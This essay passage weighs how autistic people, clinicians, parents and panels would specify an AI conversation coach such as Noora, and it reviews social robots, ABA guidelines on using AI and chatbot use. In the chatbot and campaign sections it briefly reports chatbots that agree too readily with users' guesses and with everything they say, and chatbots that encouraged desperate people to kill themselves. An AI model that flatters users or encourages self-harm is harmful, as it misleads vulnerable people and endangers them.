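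The developers' best argument is that users are volunteers, because an adult who asks for help with small talk should be able to get it. The argument is weaker for an 11-year-old whose parents signed the form, or for an intern who wants to please a job coach. The 20 early testers also had less influence than "testing by autistic people" may suggest, because the team had already chosen the program's purpose when it consulted them.

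In the Autism Answers Back blog post *Noora*, an autistic critic accepts that the program raised scores but objects that only the autistic person learns to adapt. Koegel and colleagues discuss the double empathy problem but, as the critic points out, didn't measure whether the conversations felt better to the autistic participants or whether their partners understood them better. The critic imagines a different Noora, in which autistic people write the sample answers, users choose a style to practice, and non-autistic people take lessons too.

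This is a strong objection to how the trial defined success, but a weaker reason to withhold the program. A man who keeps losing jobs because his colleagues think he is cold can't wait for them all to take a course. *NeuroBridge* (2025) does describe such a course, an AI simulation that teaches non-autistic people how an autistic person might interpret what they say. After trying it, all 12 participants called autism a social difference that "needs understanding by others." Its lead researcher, Rukhshan Haroon, told Disability Insider (2026) that many users found the autistic interpretations obvious in hindsight, though they had never thought of them. Twelve people's opinions just after a lesson don't show that they treat autistic colleagues better, but an employer could offer both programs.

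### Four specifications for the same program

A specification for Noora would have to set out who defines a good reply, what the program measures, what it must not train and when it stops. The table takes the reasoning behind each of the four answers and applies it to these questions.

| Whose judgment | Who defines a good reply | What to measure | What it may not train | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
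| Parents and clinicians | Clinicians, for skills that parents consider important | Replies to real people, then friendships and work | Habits that only make other people comfortable | When the user reaches an agreed level or no longer benefits |
| Disability rights movement | Autistic people | Whether both speakers felt understood, and how tiring it was | Sounding non-autistic for its own sake | When the remaining problem is how others react |
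| Treated person | The user, who can change the definition | Progress toward the user's own goals, and what the user thinks of it later | Anything the user hasn't asked for | When the user says so |
| Shared procedure | A panel that includes autistic users | Outcomes the panel chose before launch | Whatever the panel has ruled out | At a review the panel has scheduled, or earlier if the user leaves |

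The existing Noora is closest to the clinicians' version. Clinicians would accept "Me too," since the human checkers did, and correct the grader until its scores matched theirs. They would also need a better rule for when to end the lessons. The trial turned away anyone who scored above 60 percent in the first call because they didn't need the program, but it had no such rule for users who passed that mark later.

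If disabled people's organizations wrote the instructions, Noora would treat "Me too" as a good reply and might add, as neutral information, that some listeners hear it as a change of subject. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's rule against using attention as a reward might exclude Noora's praise, though the confetti came from autistic testers' feedback. The movement's objection to the scoring is easy to test, because autistic adults could rescore the 60 video calls that the researchers recorded. If they accepted many replies that the specialists had rejected, part of the supposed deficit came from the scoring. If they mostly agreed with the specialists, the critics would have to rely on their other arguments.

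Under the third answer, Noora would begin by asking what the user wants. One man might want it to point out every "Me too" because he is applying for a job in customer service, while another might want help only with condolences. The first could choose to practice sounding exactly like his non-autistic coworkers. The program couldn't frighten him into it by saying nobody likes people who talk about themselves, because he would then be choosing based on a falsehood. It would ask for his opinion again months later, preferably after a break from the lessons, since weeks of praise can change what a person wants. It would also ask people who left why they did. In the trial, one user stopped after six days and 55 exercises, yet the paper reports that everyone completed the intervention. That user may have been busy or may have disliked the program.

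A panel of autistic users, clinicians, parents and employers could mark "Me too" as contested, and Noora would then explain both views and give no grade. The panel's membership would matter a great deal, because a panel of mostly clinicians might well reproduce the present program. The process would also be slow, because if members disagreed about one statement in ten, they would have 33 to argue over before the first lesson.

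### Where they agree and where they conflict

Under all four specifications, Noora would not simply mark "Me too" as wrong. Designers would judge the program by what happens outside it, so they would treat the 71 percent as a check on the software, not as evidence of success. An adult who wants ordinary conversation practice could have it and stop whenever she likes. Designers could make these changes without settling the larger dispute.

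The answers conflict when an autistic woman of 28 wants to sound exactly like her coworkers. The third answer allows it, while the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's guidance would seem to forbid it. A clinician would probably agree to help her but might warn that it could be exhausting, and a panel could decide for or against it.

A 12-year-old who refuses to use Noora poses a different problem. The trial's researchers excluded two adolescents who didn't assent, but no research ethics committee protects him at home. If his parents have the final say, they could insist, as they do with homework, though it is hard to argue that he must learn small talk at 12 when he could still learn it at 20. If his judgment counts for more, the lessons end. The disability movement would ask what is making conversation at school so difficult.

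Suppose instead that a company offers Noora only to its autistic employees. Their participation is voluntary only if refusing has no negative consequences for them, which is hard to guarantee when the manager can see who signed up. Disability organizations would want the managers to take lessons too. A panel might agree, but if the company pays for the program, it has more power than its one vote on the panel gives it.

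### Robots that teach social skills

Researchers were building robots for autistic people long before Noora, usually without giving autistic people much say. In a review of 142 papers from 2016 to 2022, Rizvi found that 122 put the entire burden of adapting on autistic people. Nearly one-fifth of the studies didn't include autistic people's views at any stage, and 86 percent included no adults. The robots often acted as mentors, for example in eye-contact training. Rizvi notes that autistic children tend to prefer robots that don't look human, but only 13.9 percent of the studies used such robots.

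Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (2024) examined earlier reviews of the field and found that only one seriously considered autistic people's priorities for research, and autistic people had helped produce it. Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues looked at technology for autistic children more broadly and concluded that its purposes reflect what non-autistic society expects, so the children become secondary. These reviews criticize how researchers chose their goals. They don't show that every robot is useless, and a child may enjoy practicing with a machine that never gets impatient.

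The history of Moxie, a robot that Embodied designed to teach autistic children social skills, is a reason to plan for the end of a program as well. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, the company's chief executive said that children could easily think of Moxie as a real being. In 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing and could no longer pay for the servers that the robots needed. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) summarizes the journalist Sara Harrison's report on what followed, including a parent's post that an autistic child was "devastated." The lessons should not end because a company has run out of money under any of the four answers. A manufacturer could set aside enough money to give a few months' notice, or build a robot that keeps some functions offline.

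Designers who aren't building for autistic people also make choices that affect them. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who make chatbots, robots and other human-like AI. Twelve hadn't considered what neurodivergent users might need, and 12 didn't discuss how their systems might influence people's ideas of normal communication. One thought text-only communication was "overly robotic," although many autistic people prefer it. Several said that accessibility was another team's job or that their organization had other priorities. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but if each team leaves these questions to another, nobody decides whose idea of friendliness the product follows.

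### AI that drafts therapy goals

Providers of applied behavior analysis can also use AI to help write the goals. Their trade association, the Council of Autism Service Providers, covers this in *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis*, along with AI that writes session notes or helps estimate how many hours a child needs. Under the guidelines, practitioners are fully responsible for clinical documents, and organizations should explain the risks to clients and, where possible, let families choose a service without AI. The glossary gives the example of a program that fills in a goal with the wrong skill.

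These protections help against careless automation, but they do less to prevent a goal that is accurate and well written but unwelcome. The guidelines define socially important changes as ones that benefit the person receiving the service. They also recommend that providers keep evaluating how AI affects the client and family, but leave most of that evaluation to the providers. The listed contributors come from therapy companies, consultancies and professional groups, and none is listed as representing an autistic people's organization.

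A model trained on past treatment plans could easily repeat old goals, because insurers paid for those plans and the wording is familiar. A busy analyst might then approve a goal of five seconds of eye contact without thinking about it. To make that less likely, the software could require the analyst to enter a reason specific to the child before saving such a goal, and include a field for what the child has said or shown about it. Clinicians would still decide, but parents could see whether anyone had filled in the field.

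### General chatbots as social coaches

Many autistic people already use ordinary chatbots for social advice, with no therapist choosing the goal. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. Some users pasted in confusing messages to find out what the sender meant, or had the chatbot soften a blunt email to a colleague. One was relieved not to have to mask with an AI because "it won't get offended." Another, overwhelmed at a public pool, typed a plea for help and got useful advice.

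The same help can end up replacing a person's own communication. One person came to rely on ChatGPT for every email and described the result as "the ultimate masking," with algorithms talking to people on the user's behalf. Ma and colleagues also found complaints that the chatbot agreed too readily, including with people's guesses about their own diagnosis. These posts show that a user can choose a tool freely and later dislike what it has done, which is why the third specification includes getting the user's opinion more than once. They can't show how common either experience is, since people with unremarkable experiences rarely write about them.

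Elías López, a data analyst who learned at 30 that he was autistic, uses an AI companion app called Paradot. He told Scientific American that it was "like a training ground where I can feel safe," and that practicing there had helped him tell people he is autistic. Their reactions were very different from what he had feared. López chose the skill, and it made him more open about his autism. He also complains that the app's characters "say 'yes' to everything."

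People still have little evidence to help them choose among these tools. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only ten studies that met its criteria by February 2025, including Noora's trial. *SocialWise* (2026) describes a newer conversation coach that 34 people rated 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, and all of them would recommend it. Such ratings show that people like a program, but they don't measure whether it improves their conversations with other people.

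### The campaign against AI in autism therapy

Some autistic people reject these tools altogether. The board of Autistics for Autistics argues in A4A Ontario's *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) that "people need people" and that AI can't replace human connection. It says that therapy centers, to save their owners money, are using conversational agents with children as young as three while the therapist watches from another room. It also points to chatbots that have encouraged desperate people to kill themselves. The board describes the group as the first autistic-led organization to issue such a statement and hopes others will follow.

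The board's objection goes further than the blog's objection to Noora because it concerns the machine as well as the goal. The blog's author could accept a coach that autistic people had designed and that taught both sides, but the board's objection would still apply. The disability rights answer therefore doesn't produce a single specification, and a designer following it would have to ask which autistic people to consult.

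The board's warning about dangerous advice applies more to open-ended chatbots than to Noora, whose statements and sample answers people checked beforehand. Whether AI replaces human contact, as the board claims, depends on how people use it. Ten short exercises a day leave plenty of time for friends, and López used his app to prepare for conversations with people. The board's fear would be justified if an insurer paid for a chatbot instead of a therapist. Its statement is most persuasive about small children, who can't weigh these risks for themselves as adults can.

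Koegel's team has developed an app that uses short videos as rewards to teach words to autistic children who are just starting to talk. Its goal is much easier to defend than Noora's, because nearly everyone in the autism dispute wants children to be able to communicate. But these children can't volunteer as Noora's adult users did, and a child may say "ball" to a tablet because she likes the video. The researchers could count how often she uses a new word with her parents when the tablet is off, and let her stop using the app when she has had enough.
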